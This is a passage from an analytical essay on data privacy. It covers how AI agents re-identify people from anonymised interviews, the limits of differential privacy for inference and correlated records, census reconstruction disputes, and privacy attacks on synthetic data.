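The privacy instruction has the best average, but it isn't really a defence for published data, because the attacker writes the instructions. It also worked less well than the answers suggested, because in 37% of the responses that withheld a name, the agent had already found it in its search results, where anyone reading the log could see it. Ko and colleagues found that a similar instruction could make an agent less useful. It cut the rate at which Claude 4.5 located a named target in their paired tables from 98% to 3%, but the model's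 score on the assigned task fell from 0.99 to 0.45. With the instruction, GPT-5's rate was 2%, and its score fell by only 0.05.

Language models can also anonymise an interview by rewriting it before publication. In an earlier method, one model guesses personal attributes from the text and another rewrites it until the guesses fail. Li and colleagues' system, AURA, uses this process to find the risky passages, then generates several safer replacements for only those passages. It selects the version that leaks least and considers usefulness only to break ties.

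To measure how useful the rewritten interviews remained, the researchers paired facts about who each speaker was with facts about what they said. They counted a pair as preserved if a model could still recover both facts from the rewritten interview. Keeping both facts matters for research because "a nurse distrusts AI summaries" is more useful than "someone distrusts AI summaries".

| Method | Speakers identified, out of 53 | Pairs of facts kept |
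|---|---|---|
| Masking software | 26–40 | 95.6% |
| One request to a model, with detailed instructions | 23–33 | 96.5% |
| One request to a model, with brief instructions | 11–18 | 87.0% |
| Earlier anonymiser | 10–12 | 66.3% |
| AURA, with a list for each interview | 0–7 | 72–76% |
| Differentially private rewriting, ε = 10 per token | 0 | 0% |
| Differentially private rewriting, ε = 100 per token | 3–13 | 55.2% |

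The ranges cover three attacking models. The budgets are per token (a word or part of a word), so they are not comparable with an ε for a whole person. Giving a model detailed instructions protected speakers less than giving it brief ones, apparently because the detailed ones also specified what to preserve. AURA beat the earlier anonymiser on both measures, and it beat the differentially private method at every setting that left the text reasonably useful. Human readers judged that 87% of AURA's rewritten passages introduced no false information.

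AURA offers no guarantee, and seven identifications out of 53 is 13%. Even where an attacker found nobody, the sample is too small to rule out a true rate of nearly 7%. GPT-5.4 Mini identified six or seven speakers in rewritten interviews where Gemini 3 Flash identified two or fewer. Both are small models, and considerably stronger ones are now available. The attackers also weren't told how AURA works, information a serious opponent would use.

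The realistic-attacker approach can still justify publishing some interviews, but it requires much more than it did before agents. Besides removing names, a hospital would have to rewrite each interview and then test it with the best agents it can get.

### What would settle the question

No study has yet measured how often agents identify ordinary people who meant to stay anonymous and checked the answers with those people. The Swiss location study comes closest, and researchers could copy its design for text. They would interview volunteers from many occupations, including people with no online presence, then clean or rewrite the transcripts as a careful publisher would. Several current agents would try repeatedly to identify the person in each transcript, some of them given a description of the cleaning method. The researchers would count right names, wrong names and refusals to guess.

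They should also have competent people attempt the same task on a sample of the transcripts, using an ordinary search engine. None of the studies above measured how well human investigators do this, so nobody knows how much agents add to what a motivated intruder could already do.

The two sides could agree in advance on how to interpret the results. If the best agents correctly named several percent of speakers from carefully rewritten text, and most of the names they gave were right, publishers would have to rely on access controls or differentially private summaries. A rate below one in a thousand would support releasing the rewritten text, at least until the next generation of models. Proving a rate that low would require about 3,000 volunteers and no correct identifications.

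## Whether learning from general patterns breaches privacy

Unlike the agents in the re-identification experiments, an insurer usually already has the person's name and wants to know more about them. The insurer that raised Alice's premium after reading about smoking and lung disease had always charged everyone the same, assuming that about one customer in fifteen would get the disease. Suppose the study covered 10,000 people, and 600 of the 4,000 smokers had the disease but only 60 of the 6,000 non-smokers did. Because Alice smokes, the insurer now puts her risk at 15%. If she was one of the 600 and the researchers had left her out, the figure would have been 599 out of 3,999, or 14.98%, and her premium would still have gone up.

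People who think differential privacy withstands agents and people who think it addresses the wrong problem can agree on all of these numbers but disagree about whether the study, or the insurer, breached Alice's privacy. Agents make the question more pressing because a single agent can find hundreds of such studies and apply them to one customer.

### Why no useful release can teach nothing about anyone

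The ideal that a database should reveal nothing new about a person goes back to the statistician Tore Dalenius in 1977. The smoking study fails it, and Dwork and Naor (2010) proved in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* that no useful release can meet it against every attacker. In their example, people's exact heights are secret, and a database gives the average height of women of each nationality. An attacker has heard that Terry Gross, an American radio presenter, is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. The remark reveals little by itself, but combined with the database it reveals her exact height, even if she isn't in the data.

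The proof replaces the remark with a coded hint:

1. Somebody who can see the data picks a secret, such as patient 6's diagnosis, and writes it as a string of bits, y.
2. This person works out what the release will teach its readers and distils those facts into a random-looking string, r, of the same length as y. This is possible if the facts are hard enough to guess beforehand.
3. The attacker receives the method of distillation and y ⊕ r, which is y with a bit flipped wherever r has a 1.

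The hint is like an encrypted message with r as its key, and the attacker can compute r only after the release. Adding noise to the release doesn't stop the attack, because Dwork and Naor use error-correcting codes that let the attacker recover r from approximate answers. The attack therefore works with any release accurate enough to be useful.

Dwork and Naor admit that this attacker is "arguably contrived", because someone who already knows the secret has to write the hint. But ordinary remarks can work the same way. If a colleague posts that Alice earns exactly the median for her grade, readers learn her salary when the employer publishes the median. An agent is well suited to finding such posts.

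Differential privacy therefore guarantees Alice only that, if a release leads to something bad, "it will not be the presence of her data that causes it".

### The argument that statistical inference is harmless

Ten researchers, including three of the four who introduced differential privacy, defended this position in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (Bun, Desfontaines and colleagues, 2021). They were responding to a working paper by Kenny and colleagues on the US Census Bureau's plan to use differential privacy for the 2020 census results. Part of the working paper tested whether the new data could still be used to guess people's ethnicity from their surnames and addresses.

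The guessing method combines two population statistics. Suppose a census block is 80% White and 20% Black, and one in 1,000 White Americans and one in 100 Black Americans have a certain surname. For a resident with that surname, the odds of being Black are 0.2 × 0.01 to 0.8 × 0.001, or 2.5 to 1, a probability of about 71%. Kenny and colleagues made such predictions for about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina. They found that the predictions were about as accurate with differentially private data as with the 2010 data, and concluded that the differentially private method might not protect everyone's privacy.

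Bun and colleagues thought the result showed the method working as intended. The prediction would change if the voter moved across the country, so it reflects how names, places and ethnicity are correlated, not a fact taken from the voter's census form. They compare it to telling a smoker about a higher cancer risk that researchers established before the smoker was born. "To conclude otherwise is to define science to be a privacy attack," they write.

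The argument that learning from general patterns doesn't breach privacy is convincing for large groups. But the ethnic makeup of a block with four residents is mostly a fact about those four people, so it is hard to call it a population pattern. Differential privacy deals with such cases without anyone having to decide which groups are too small, because at a small ε the noise hides a count of four. The argument also leaves out what happens to the person afterwards. A lender who rejects an applicant because of a predicted ethnicity does the same harm whether or not the prediction used the applicant's own data.

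### When other people's records give someone away

Patterns within a family or household are harder to classify. Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala argued in 2011 that differential privacy can fail to protect people whose records are related. *Rethinking Disclosure Prevention with Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (2023) recounts one of their examples, a medical database in which Bob's data is perfectly correlated with many other patients' data.

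Suppose Bob lives in a household of ten and a disease infects either all of them or none. The hospital publishes the number of cases at Bob's address with Laplace noise at ε = 1. The true count is 0 or 10, and the noise usually moves it by only one or two. If the hospital publishes 9.6, a neighbour who thought there was a 1% chance that Bob was infected can be 99% sure that he was. Bob couldn't have prevented this by refusing to take part, because leaving out his record would only have lowered the true count from 10 to 9. Only the weaker bound for a group of ten limits what the neighbour can infer. At ε = 0.1, that bound would keep the neighbour's belief to at most 2.7%, but the protection would be lost if a hundred records were linked in this way.

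*Differential Privacy is Vulnerable to Correlated Data*, by Mittal and two colleagues, describes an attack of this kind on data from Gowalla, a location-sharing social network. The attack used people's friendships to infer their locations from differentially private answers. The paper proposes adding more noise when records depend more strongly on one another, but this method assumes that the data holder knows exactly how strong the dependence is. That was already a demanding assumption in 2016, and an agent can now find relationships the data holder doesn't know about, such as those between cousins, housemates or running partners.

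Frank McSherry, another of the four who introduced differential privacy, objected in the comments under the post to the claim that the guarantee assumes independent records. McSherry argued that it conceals the data that comes *from* each person and was never meant to conceal everything *about* them. Mittal welcomed the distinction but thought that with most real datasets, including social and genetic ones, withholding your own data doesn't keep your secret.

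The exchange also exposed a problem with how the attack measured leakage. McSherry asked why the measure should be zero at ε = 0. Changchang Liu, one of Mittal's co-authors, answered that even at ε = 0 the measure is above zero for an attacker who knows how the records are related. But at ε = 0 the output doesn't depend on the data at all, so any leakage measured there must be something the attacker already knew.

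Tschantz, Sen and Datta (2017), in *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property*, explain the disagreement as a confusion between causes and correlations. In their example, Ada and her son Byron both join a survey about a genetic disease. Changing only Ada's entry in the database would change the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε, however closely she and Byron are related. But if Ada had been born with a different genetic status, Byron's might have been different too. Both entries would then change, and the factor could be as large as e^2ε.

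Both sides therefore have the mathematics right but are answering different questions. Ada probably cares more about the second, whether the survey could reveal her disease. At ε = 1, it could raise a suspicion of 1% to 6.9%, compared with the 2.7% she might expect from the advertised budget. A data holder who expects relatives to take part could tell them the larger figure.

### Inference from text that people publish themselves

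Some of the most successful attacks by language models need no dataset of other people's secrets. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a post that complains about traffic near "the Industrial Area roundabout", a crowded mall before Maghrib (the sunset prayer), and paying 28 for karak (a spiced tea) and snacks. The post names no country, but these details point strongly to Qatar. The writer also remembers coming home from school in 2010, which suggests an age between about 22 and 34 today.

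Differential privacy offers no protection here, because the author published the data directly. Protecting the model's training data wouldn't help either. A model trained with a tiny ε would have learned almost nothing about this author, but it would still have learned where people drink karak, because that pattern comes from many people's writing. The author could apply differential privacy to the post before publishing it. But the published version would then have to come out almost the same whatever the author had wanted to write, so it would convey almost nothing of the intended message.

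The best-known experiment on such inferences, *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023), asked language models to infer the location, income, sex and other attributes of real Reddit users from their profiles. The best model was correct 85% of the time on its first guess and 95% of the time when allowed three guesses.

More recently, Khan, He and colleagues (2026) reran the method from Staab and colleagues in *GraphProfiler*. It was right 88.7% of the time on synthetic profiles labelled with eight attributes, and 92.1% of the time on the age and sex of real Reddit users. The scoring was generous, because an age range counted as correct if it included the true age. But all the runs used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and the method failed on seven users only because their comment histories were too long for it. Current models would probably do better.

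Khan and colleagues' own system is slightly less accurate but cites the posts behind each guess. For the real users, it typically cited about 3% of a person's posts. A model given only those posts got 51.9% of the answers right, against 7.5% when given the same number of randomly chosen posts. So the inference needs particular things the person wrote as well as the general pattern, which makes it different from the smoking case.

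Defenders of differential privacy can correctly say that the author chose to publish those posts, but few people can judge what their posts reveal. In *Beyond PII*, Wang and Feamster (2026) asked 240 people in the United States which personal attributes a model could infer from short texts, and the participants did only a little better than chance. Researchers have also paid the problem little attention. Only 5.8% of published privacy work dealt with indirect attribute inference, according to *Position* (2025).

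### The European draft's "No Inference" test

Under the European Data Protection Board's 2026 draft, a dataset meets the No Inference criterion if nobody can draw a "specific and meaningful" inference from it. An inference is specific if it concerns one identified or identifiable person. It is meaningful if it could affect that person's rights and interests, relies on the dataset, and isn't available from general knowledge or data about the population at large.

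Under the draft, the preferred way to establish reliance is to trace how somebody reached the conclusion. This may be impossible with an AI system, so the holder can instead compare two versions of the release, one made from the original data, D, and one from D′, a copy without anything that relates to the person ("John Smith" in the draft). If the inference about John Smith "works in the same way" with both versions, it comes from the population and doesn't count. If it works only with the first, the release contains information about him.

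Differential privacy makes essentially the same comparison, and the smoking study passes this test. In one of the draft's examples, a bank uses old loan records to predict that a new applicant won't repay. The applicant was never in the records, so by this test the prediction doesn't breach their privacy.

The draft sets no ε, however. A footnote says only that the inference should produce a "significantly different" belief, one that could change what someone does. At ε = 1, a release can move a belief from 60% to 80%. That is significant to an insurer who refuses cover above 75%, but not to one who refuses it above 90%. Holders who want to use differential privacy to meet the criterion must therefore choose and defend their own ε.

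Differential privacy has to hold for every possible dataset and output, whereas the draft's standard covers only one release and the inferences someone can draw from it. That makes the draft's comparison easier to carry out but also easier to get wrong. If a hospital adds noise to a count and runs the procedure once with patient 6 and once without her, most of the difference between the two figures may be noise. A sound test would use many runs to compare how likely each output is with and without her.

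The draft is stricter in one respect, because D′ leaves out all the data relating to John Smith, whoever supplied it. If the data were text messages, the holder would have to remove Bob's messages about Alice's divorce as well as Alice's own, whereas a guarantee covering only what Alice wrote would leave Bob's in. Byron's genetic record arguably relates to Ada too, and if regulators agree, the test will cover some of the family cases that the usual unit of privacy misses.

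The draft also distinguishes an inference about a person from the data behind it. "Green is a popular colour" is anonymous, but if someone infers from it that Connor likes green, that inference is personal data. By the same reasoning, the smoking study can be anonymous while the risk score in Alice's file falls under the GDPR.

### Why an attack needs a baseline

The Bun and colleagues statement was part of a longer dispute about whether the 2010 census had exposed anyone. The Census Bureau published more than 150 billion statistics from that census, according to *Ted is writing things*, and its main protection was to swap some households' details. The Bureau later tested whether an attacker could reconstruct individual answers from the tables. *Shots taken, shots returned regarding the Census' motivation for using differential privacy* (Hullman, 2021) describes how this experiment motivated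 the switch to differential privacy, over which Alabama sued.

An attacker can work backwards from published tables by solving equations. For example, the tables for a block with three residents might give a mean age of 44, a median age of 30 and a mean age of 54 for the two oldest. The three ages add up to 132 and the two oldest to 108, so the youngest resident is 24. The middle one is 30, which leaves 78 for the oldest. With enough tables, the attacker can add sex, race and ethnicity to each age. The attacker then looks for a known resident of the block whose age and sex match one of these records, and learns that person's race and ethnicity from it.

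In the Bureau's test, such an attacker could infer race and ethnicity for 85% of people and was right 75% of the time. Francis (2022), in *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack*, matched this accuracy without any equations by guessing that each person had the majority race and ethnicity of their block, an idea borrowed from the historian Steven Ruggles and colleagues. This method gave an answer for 98% of people, and for 11% of people it was right every time. It needed only an address and tables that the new differentially private method had already protected. Francis calls this a "non-attack" because census tables are supposed to show who lives where.

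The comparison shows that a 75% success rate is not by itself evidence of a leak. But it doesn't show that the 2010 tables were safe, because an average can hide the people most at risk. The invented figures below give an attacker's belief about three people. The second and third live on the same ten-person block, where nine residents are White and one is Asian. The attacker knows both people's ages and sexes and has exact tables.

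| What the attacker believes | Before the release | After a release without the person's record | After the actual release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice, a smoker, will get lung disease | 7% | 15% | 15% |
| A White resident is White | 60% | 89% | 100% |
| The Asian resident is Asian | 6% | 3% | 100% |

Guessing the majority race gives the correct answer for nine of the ten residents, but not for the one whom the tables expose most. A fair test of a census attack should therefore report results separately for people whose race differs from that of most of their neighbours. If the attack still identifies their race correctly, the information must have come from their own answers.

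*An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment* (2023), by researchers at the Census Bureau and several universities, compares three ways of measuring risk, which correspond to looking only at the table's last column, comparing it with the first, and comparing it with the middle one. None met all of the researchers' criteria. Comparing the last column with the middle one, as differential privacy does, met the most, and looking at the last column alone met the fewest.

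Results of attacks by agents also need to be compared with a baseline. If 70% of the users in a test are men, a program that always answers "male" scores 70%, so a model's accuracy on sex means little without that figure. Re-identification needs less correction for chance, because a random guess is very unlikely to pick the right person out of sixty million. It still helps to run the attack without the target's record, as Narayanan and Shmatikov did with the Netflix ratings.

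Better baselines might not have ended the argument over the census. Nanayakkara and Hullman (2022), in *What's Driving Conflicts Around Differential Privacy for the U.S. Census*, found that the two sides had different ideas of what confidentiality means, although most of the public debate was about accuracy. On 4 June 2026 the US Commerce Department banned "noise infusion" from the statistics of the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. The order took effect at once, without public comment, according to Georgetown CCF's *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026). The order directs the agencies to make categories coarser instead, as k-anonymity does, and to suppress figures only as a last resort.

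The agencies' legal duty of confidentiality still applies. In *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, Desfontaines expects detailed releases to become either useless or unsafe, because attackers can solve equations much more easily when every figure is exact. Noise forces them to work with probabilities and consider baselines. An agent that can write and run code can solve the exact equations for anyone who asks.

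### What evidence could settle, and what it couldn't

An experiment could measure how much of what an agent learns from a release comes from the target's own record. Researchers would recruit volunteers, including some families, and compute a set of health statistics from their records. They would then ask agents with web search about each volunteer's health under four conditions: no release, a release that leaves out the volunteer, one that also leaves out the volunteer's relatives, and the full release. The volunteers would check the agents' answers.

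If most of the improvement disappeared when the researchers removed the volunteer's record, a small ε would prevent most of what people fear from such releases, and the objection about general patterns would matter little in practice. If most of it remained until they removed the relatives' records, data holders would need to set privacy budgets for whole families. The agents might also do nearly as well with no release at all, by reading what the volunteers and their friends had posted, and then no rule about releases would help much.

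The experiment couldn't show whether it is wrong to learn about Alice from other people's records. If every such inference were a breach, so was the study linking smoking to lung disease, which gave smokers a good reason to quit. It seems better to allow such studies and debate how insurers may use the findings. A legislature can forbid insurers to price by smoking, or require them to disclose that they do, without restricting research. Contextual integrity is more useful in that debate than any value of ε. A commentary in Tech Policy Press, *AI Privacy and the Hidden Architecture of Harm from Inference*, proposes also regulating the capacity of AI systems to draw sensitive inferences, not only the data they use. That would be hard, because a model that can understand an ordinary post about traffic and tea can also infer where the writer lives.

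Genetic data raises a separate question about rights within families. Ada may not want Byron to join a genetic survey that could reveal her disease, while Byron may want to join because the research could help him. A smaller ε reduces the risk to Ada but also makes the survey less useful to Byron.

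## Whether synthetic data protects the people behind it

Synthetic data can reveal a good deal about some of the people whose records were used to generate it. A hospital that can't anonymize its records well enough could publish synthetic ones instead, and companies that sell synthetic data often describe it as anonymous. The patients in it are invented, so an agent can't find their names, but the program that generates them is built from real records.

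### How programs make synthetic records

The simplest generators count how often each value occurs in each column (these counts are called marginals) and then draw every column separately. In the eight-patient table, half the patients live in 402* and half have cancer, so about a quarter of the synthetic patients would have both, compared with half of the real ones, which hides the cancer cluster. A Bayesian network keeps such links by learning some columns conditional on others, for example how common each diagnosis is in each area. It would give cancer to every synthetic patient from 402*, which is accurate but reveals patient 6's diagnosis to the neighbour, just as the 4-anonymous table did.

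Newer generators learn the links between columns directly from the data. A generative adversarial network trains two models against each other, one to generate records and the other to distinguish them from real ones. A diffusion model learns to remove noise that has been added to real records, then turns pure noise into new ones. Language models treat each row as a line of text and generate more lines like the examples in their prompt or training data.

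Some tools place each synthetic patient at a point between two real ones, without learning a model of the data. Data holders have used this method for two open medical releases. *Neighborhood Watch* (2026) describes an attack on it. Two synthetic patients who are close together probably lie on the line between the same two real patients, so an attacker can draw lines through many such pairs and look for real patients where the lines cross.

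### A patient who reappears

Suppose a hospital trains a Bayesian network on 1,000 patients, only one of whom has a particular blood disease. The network learns how common each diagnosis is and which ages, postcodes and lengths of stay go with it. For the blood disease, it has only that one patient to learn from.

| | Real patient | Synthetic patient |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Rare blood disease | Rare blood disease |
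| Sex | M | M |
| Postcode | 4033 | 4033 |
| Age | 71 | 73 |
| Days in hospital | 41 | 43 |

The numbers differ slightly because the network stores ages and lengths of stay in bands of five. Each synthetic patient has a one-in-1,000 chance of being generated with the blood disease, and any patient who has it also has the real man's other details. In a release of 1,000 synthetic patients, the chance that he reappears at least once is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. In a release of 5,000, it is over 99%.

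The file contains no real person's record, but an agent that searches for the disease and town in one record might find a charity appeal that names the patient. The file would then reveal roughly how long he was in hospital. Differential privacy rules out such a release at any finite ε unless δ is at least 0.63, because the record could not have appeared without his data.

Yao, Krčo and colleagues (2025) report a real case like this in *The DCR Delusion*. Only one person in a sample of US census records had "Holland-Netherlands" as a native country. When the researchers trained a generative adversarial network on data that included this person, 92% of the synthetic datasets contained the value, compared with none when they left the person out.

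### Attacks on files without a guarantee

Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso (2020), in *Synthetic Data*, ran the first quantitative test of how much privacy people gain when a data holder publishes synthetic records instead of real ones. The attacker has one person's full record and wants to know whether that person was in the original data. The attacker trains the same kind of generator many times on similar data, sometimes with the target's record and sometimes without it, then trains a classifier to tell the two kinds of output apart and applies it to the published file. The researchers scored each target's protection from 0, where the file is as revealing as the real data, to 1, where it doesn't help the attacker.

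Patients chosen at random scored close to 1. Among Texas hospital records, however, four of the five unusual patients scored below 0.8 with all three generators under one version of the attack. One scored almost exactly 0 with the generative adversarial network. Even the generator that draws every column separately left some people exposed. Five patients is a small sample, but Yao and colleagues attacked all 1,000 records in a dataset and found 54 that were highly vulnerable.

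Recent generators also leak. *MIDST Challenge at SaTML 2025* (Shafieinejad, He and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest in which 71 participants attacked diffusion models trained on bank transactions. When attackers could wrongly flag 10% of records outside the training data, the winning team identified 25% of the training records from the synthetic file alone, and 46% when it also had the model. Guessing would identify 10%, and a guarantee at ε = 1 would cap the figure at 27%. On average, the attack on the file alone therefore revealed no more than a fairly strict guarantee would permit. However, the average hides the risk to people with unusual records, and the contest result, unlike a guarantee, doesn't limit how well future attacks could do.

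Language models create their own privacy risk by copying digits from real records. In *When Tables Leak*, Ward, Wang and colleagues (2025) wrote each record as a string of characters and counted how many single-character changes would turn it into the nearest synthetic row. They measured success by AUC, the probability that an attack ranks a person who was in the data above one who wasn't, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For three models that imitated rows in a prompt, the average AUC was 0.54 to 0.63, but in the twenty worst runs it averaged 0.97 for two of them, Llama 3.3 70B and TabPFN-v2. The attack needed only the synthetic file, and in some of these runs, attacks that compared the values as numbers did no better than chance.

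Copying increased when the prompt contained fewer examples. One generator that had trained on the real table also leaked more when the researchers generated more rows. The leak would grow in the same way for the man with the blood disease.

### Why distance to the closest record shows little

Many vendors check their output with a measure called distance to closest record. The software measures how far each synthetic record is from the nearest training record, then does the same for a holdout set of real people whose records the generator never saw. The synthetic file usually passes if its fifth-percentile distance is at least as large as the holdout's. The idea is that synthetic patients should resemble the training patients no more closely than other real people do.

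A file of 1,000 synthetic patients could pass this test even if 49 of them were near-copies of real patients, because the fifth percentile depends on the fiftieth-closest record. The test also counts every column about equally, so one revealing value barely affects the distance. The synthetic records with "Holland-Netherlands" weren't the closest to the real person.

Ganev and De Cristofaro (2023) note in *The Inadequacy of Similarity-based Privacy Metrics* that a company could publish an exact copy of the holdout set and still pass the privacy test, because the copy's distances to the training data would be identical to the holdout set's. This would make half of the sensitive records public.

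Yao and colleagues checked how often the test misses real leaks. They generated more than 10,000 datasets using three older generators and three sources of data, and in seven of the nine combinations every dataset passed. In one of those seven, their attack reached an AUC of at least 0.8 for the 54 vulnerable records and at least 0.6 for 200 of the 1,000. Where some datasets failed, the attack worked equally well on those that passed. They also tested diffusion models, including TabDDPM. All ten TabDDPM datasets passed, but with access to the model, the attack identified more than 20% of the training records in each, without wrongly flagging any of the 200 outsiders in each test. A failed test is still useful because it catches wholesale copying, but a pass is almost no evidence that the person most at risk is protected.

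Deleting synthetic records that match real ones makes privacy worse. *Holdout-Based Fidelity and Privacy Assessment of Mixed-Type Synthetic Data* (2021), which proposed a version of the holdout comparison, warned that a missing record can reveal that the real one was in the data. Ganev and De Cristofaro drew 100,000 synthetic datasets through a filter that removed both exact and near matches, and the plotted results had gaps where the unusual people's records were.

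The test scores can leak information too. Suppose a platform reports how many rows in a file exactly match a real patient. A customer can ask for the score, add patient 6's record to the file and ask again. If the number of matches rises, she is in the real data. This attack took two requests and less than a second, and it was right every time. A longer attack altered synthetic records one column at a time, tracked how the distances changed, and recovered 78–100% of the unusual records in five datasets.

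Those results depend on repeated access to the generator and the scores. With a single file and its scores, the attack recovered 8–17% of the unusual records in the smallest dataset, along with many wrong guesses, and none in the others. A hospital that publishes one file therefore faces less risk than a company that gives customers accounts with repeated access. An agent with such an account could run the whole attack, since it takes a few thousand requests and some bookkeeping.

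Five of the twelve companies that Ganev and De Cristofaro examined offered no differential privacy and relied on these tests or similar filters. (Ganev worked for Hazy, one of the twelve, at the time.) Differentially private training didn't help when the platform still reported exact scores, and the attack recovered more than 95% of its targets even at ε = 0.1. The platform uses the real data again to compute the scores, so the guarantee on the generator doesn't cover them.

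### Generators with a guarantee

Differential privacy can protect the people behind synthetic data if every step that uses the real records satisfies it. Because differential privacy is preserved under post-processing, the guarantee then also covers the synthetic file and everything anyone does with it, including generating more rows.

The most established approach uses noisy marginals. The hospital counts patients by diagnosis, by diagnosis and area, and so on, adds noise to each table, fits a model to the noisy tables and draws synthetic patients from it. If the hospital splits a total budget of ε = 1 evenly across 20 tables, each table gets ε = 0.05, and each count gets Laplace noise with a standard deviation of about 28. The man with the blood disease adds only 1 to any count, so the noise hides him.

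Another approach is private training, in which each step limits how far any one record can move the model and adds noise to the combined change.

Private selection uses a public language model without training it further. The model, which has never seen the private interviews, writes, say, a thousand invented ones. The hospital matches each real interview to the invented one it most resembles, counts the matches for each invented interview, and adds noise to the counts. The model then writes variations on the invented interviews with the highest noisy counts, and the process repeats for several rounds, each of which uses part of the privacy budget. No phrase can pass directly from a real interview to a synthetic one, because only the noisy counts leave the hospital.

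All three approaches need some information about the data in advance, such as the range of each column and the list of possible diagnoses. Stadler and colleagues found that two existing programs read these details from the real records. At ε = 0.1, the theory required a protection score of at least 0.89, but two of the five unusual Texas patients scored below 0.1. Once the researchers supplied the details separately, most of the scores rose to the required level.

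### What the guarantee costs

Supplying the details separately made the data much worse. The average accommodation charge was about $10,000 in the real Texas samples, but above $218,000 in synthetic data from an ordinary Bayesian network that took its ranges from another year's records. Taking the ranges from the real sample cut the typical error from $215,000 to $9,000, but three of the five unusual patients then had very little protection at any ε. A data holder with a public codebook can avoid much of this problem, but holders of small, unusual datasets often have no such source.

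Stadler and colleagues also trained programs to predict a patient's risk of dying, in five categories.

| Training data | Accuracy with 1,000 patients | Accuracy with 5,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Real records | 72.2% | 74.2% |
| Bayesian network | 68.0% | 68.9% |
| Differentially private Bayesian network, ε = 10 | 62.0% | 68.4% |

With 5,000 patients, the noise caused almost no loss, and most of the remaining loss came from the network's simple model of the data. The noise caused a six-point loss with 1,000 patients, even when the privacy budget was too large to give a meaningful guarantee.

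Rare groups lose the most accuracy because noise distorts small counts more. Stadler and colleagues tested how much one unusual patient's record helped a program predict the outcome for a similar patient. In one case, the record raised the chance of a correct prediction by 19 percentage points, and conventional anonymization preserved that gain. Synthetic data at ε = 1 reduced it to 2 points. Better methods can reduce unnecessary losses, but a guarantee that hides one patient must also hide whatever doctors could learn only from that patient. For a disease with a dozen known cases, supervised access to the real records seems better than synthetic data.

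### Synthetic text

Language models write fluent synthetic interviews, but these aren't necessarily private. *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that attackers may still be able to detect who was in the original collection. It also cites research in which the amount of verbatim copying didn't reliably predict what information someone could extract by questioning a model, so a search for copied sentences would miss some leaks.

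Early results for private training were poor. Ward and colleagues tested a differentially private generator, based on the 2019 language model GPT-2, that wrote tables as text at ε = 10. Their attack did no better than chance against it, but programs trained on its output also did no better than chance at their own task, as would be expected from a generator that ignored its data.

*Guided Diffusion for Trustworthy Synthetic Text Generation* (2026) improves on earlier methods with a diffusion model that writes text by filling in masked words over many steps. The system steers the writing towards a privacy-protected numerical summary of what the private texts are about. On two datasets, its output matched the originals more closely and was more useful for later tasks than text from private training or from Private Evolution, the best-known private selection method. The system was also much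 faster than Private Evolution. These comparisons with other private methods don't show that the text can replace real interviews.

Rare speakers remain a problem with any method. In private selection, the noise hides the one vote cast by the man with the blood disease, and if the public model never generates a patient like him, he has no similar record to vote for. But facts that many people mention can survive the noise, as with the Panama Papers, so synthetic interviews might still name a surgeon whom hundreds of patients complained about.

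### Whether a stronger attacker changes the result

In *SoK: Reconstruction Attacks on Synthetic Tabular Data*, Golob, Pentyala and De Cock (2026) tested fourteen attacks on thirteen ways of making a data release. Their attacks won a 2025 contest run by NIST. The attacker knows a few facts about someone, such as age, sex and education, and uses the released file to guess the rest. Scores run from 0 to 100, and correct guesses of rare values count for more.

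The choice of generator mattered far more than the choice of attack. On a census dataset, the best attack averaged 28.2 and a standard, widely available method averaged 26.5. The standard method scored 16.0 against a differentially private generator at ε = 0.1 and 52.3 against a table made k-anonymous by suppressing rare records.

They also ran the attacks on people who weren't in the data, which provided the baseline that the census dispute lacked. In this test the attacker knew everything about a person except whether their income was high or low, so a score of 50 is no better than guessing.

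| Method | People in the data | People not in the data | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressing rare records | 92.8 | 72.8 | 20.0 |
| Diffusion model (TabDDPM) | 86.4 | 72.9 | 13.5 |
| Synthpop, a statistical generator | 73.7 | 72.1 | 1.6 |
| Generative adversarial network (CTGAN) | 51.2 | 50.7 | 0.5 |
| Noisy marginals (MST), ε = 1 | 54.9 | 54.7 | 0.2 |
| Noisy marginals (MST), ε = 1,000 | 59.9 | 58.9 | 1.0 |

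Synthpop and the diffusion model revealed the same amount about people outside their training data, but the diffusion model also exposed the people it was trained on. The small difference for CTGAN is an average, and the person from the Netherlands was in CTGAN's training data, so a small average difference doesn't show that a generator protects everyone it was trained on.

An agent's main advantage over the attackers in these studies is that it can find more facts to start from. The standard method scored 12.5 when the attacker knew three facts about each person and 28.0 with six, but only 30.7 with ten. An agent can collect six facts about most people with an online presence, so attackers who know only three are unrealistic. It can also write and run the code for attacks that used to require a specialist. Synthetic data without a formal guarantee is therefore likely to become less safe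 as agents improve, especially for unusual people, whose records an agent can match to a name.

At a small ε, the bound holds however good the agent is. The protection at a large ε is harder to judge. Golob and colleagues found that raising ε from 0.1 to 10 raised their attackers' scores by 5.7 to 11.4 points, depending on the generator, while raising it from 10 to 1,000 added at most 3.4. They think the attacks level off because these generators can represent only simple patterns, however little noise there is. If so, the protection at large ε comes from the generator's limitations, and a language model, which can represent much more complex patterns, might not provide it. Earlier work that they cite found that membership inference against two of the same generators keeps improving up to ε = 1,000.

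An experiment could show how far the measured protection extends. Researchers would take hospital records and interviews from consenting volunteers, add invented patients with rare combinations of details, and leave half of these people out of the generator's data. They would make synthetic versions with an ordinary language model and with private methods at ε = 1, 10 and 100. Current agents would attack each version using web search and the generator's code. The researchers would compare the agents' success on people inside and outside the data, and report results for the rarest 1% separately.

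If the difference for the rarest people stayed near zero at ε = 10, hospitals would have some reason to accept budgets of that size, though they would need to repeat the test as agents improved. If the difference grew with each new generation of agents, only budgets small enough for the bound itself to protect people would be safe, because hospitals cannot withdraw a file once they have released it.

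## What differential privacy can protect in free text

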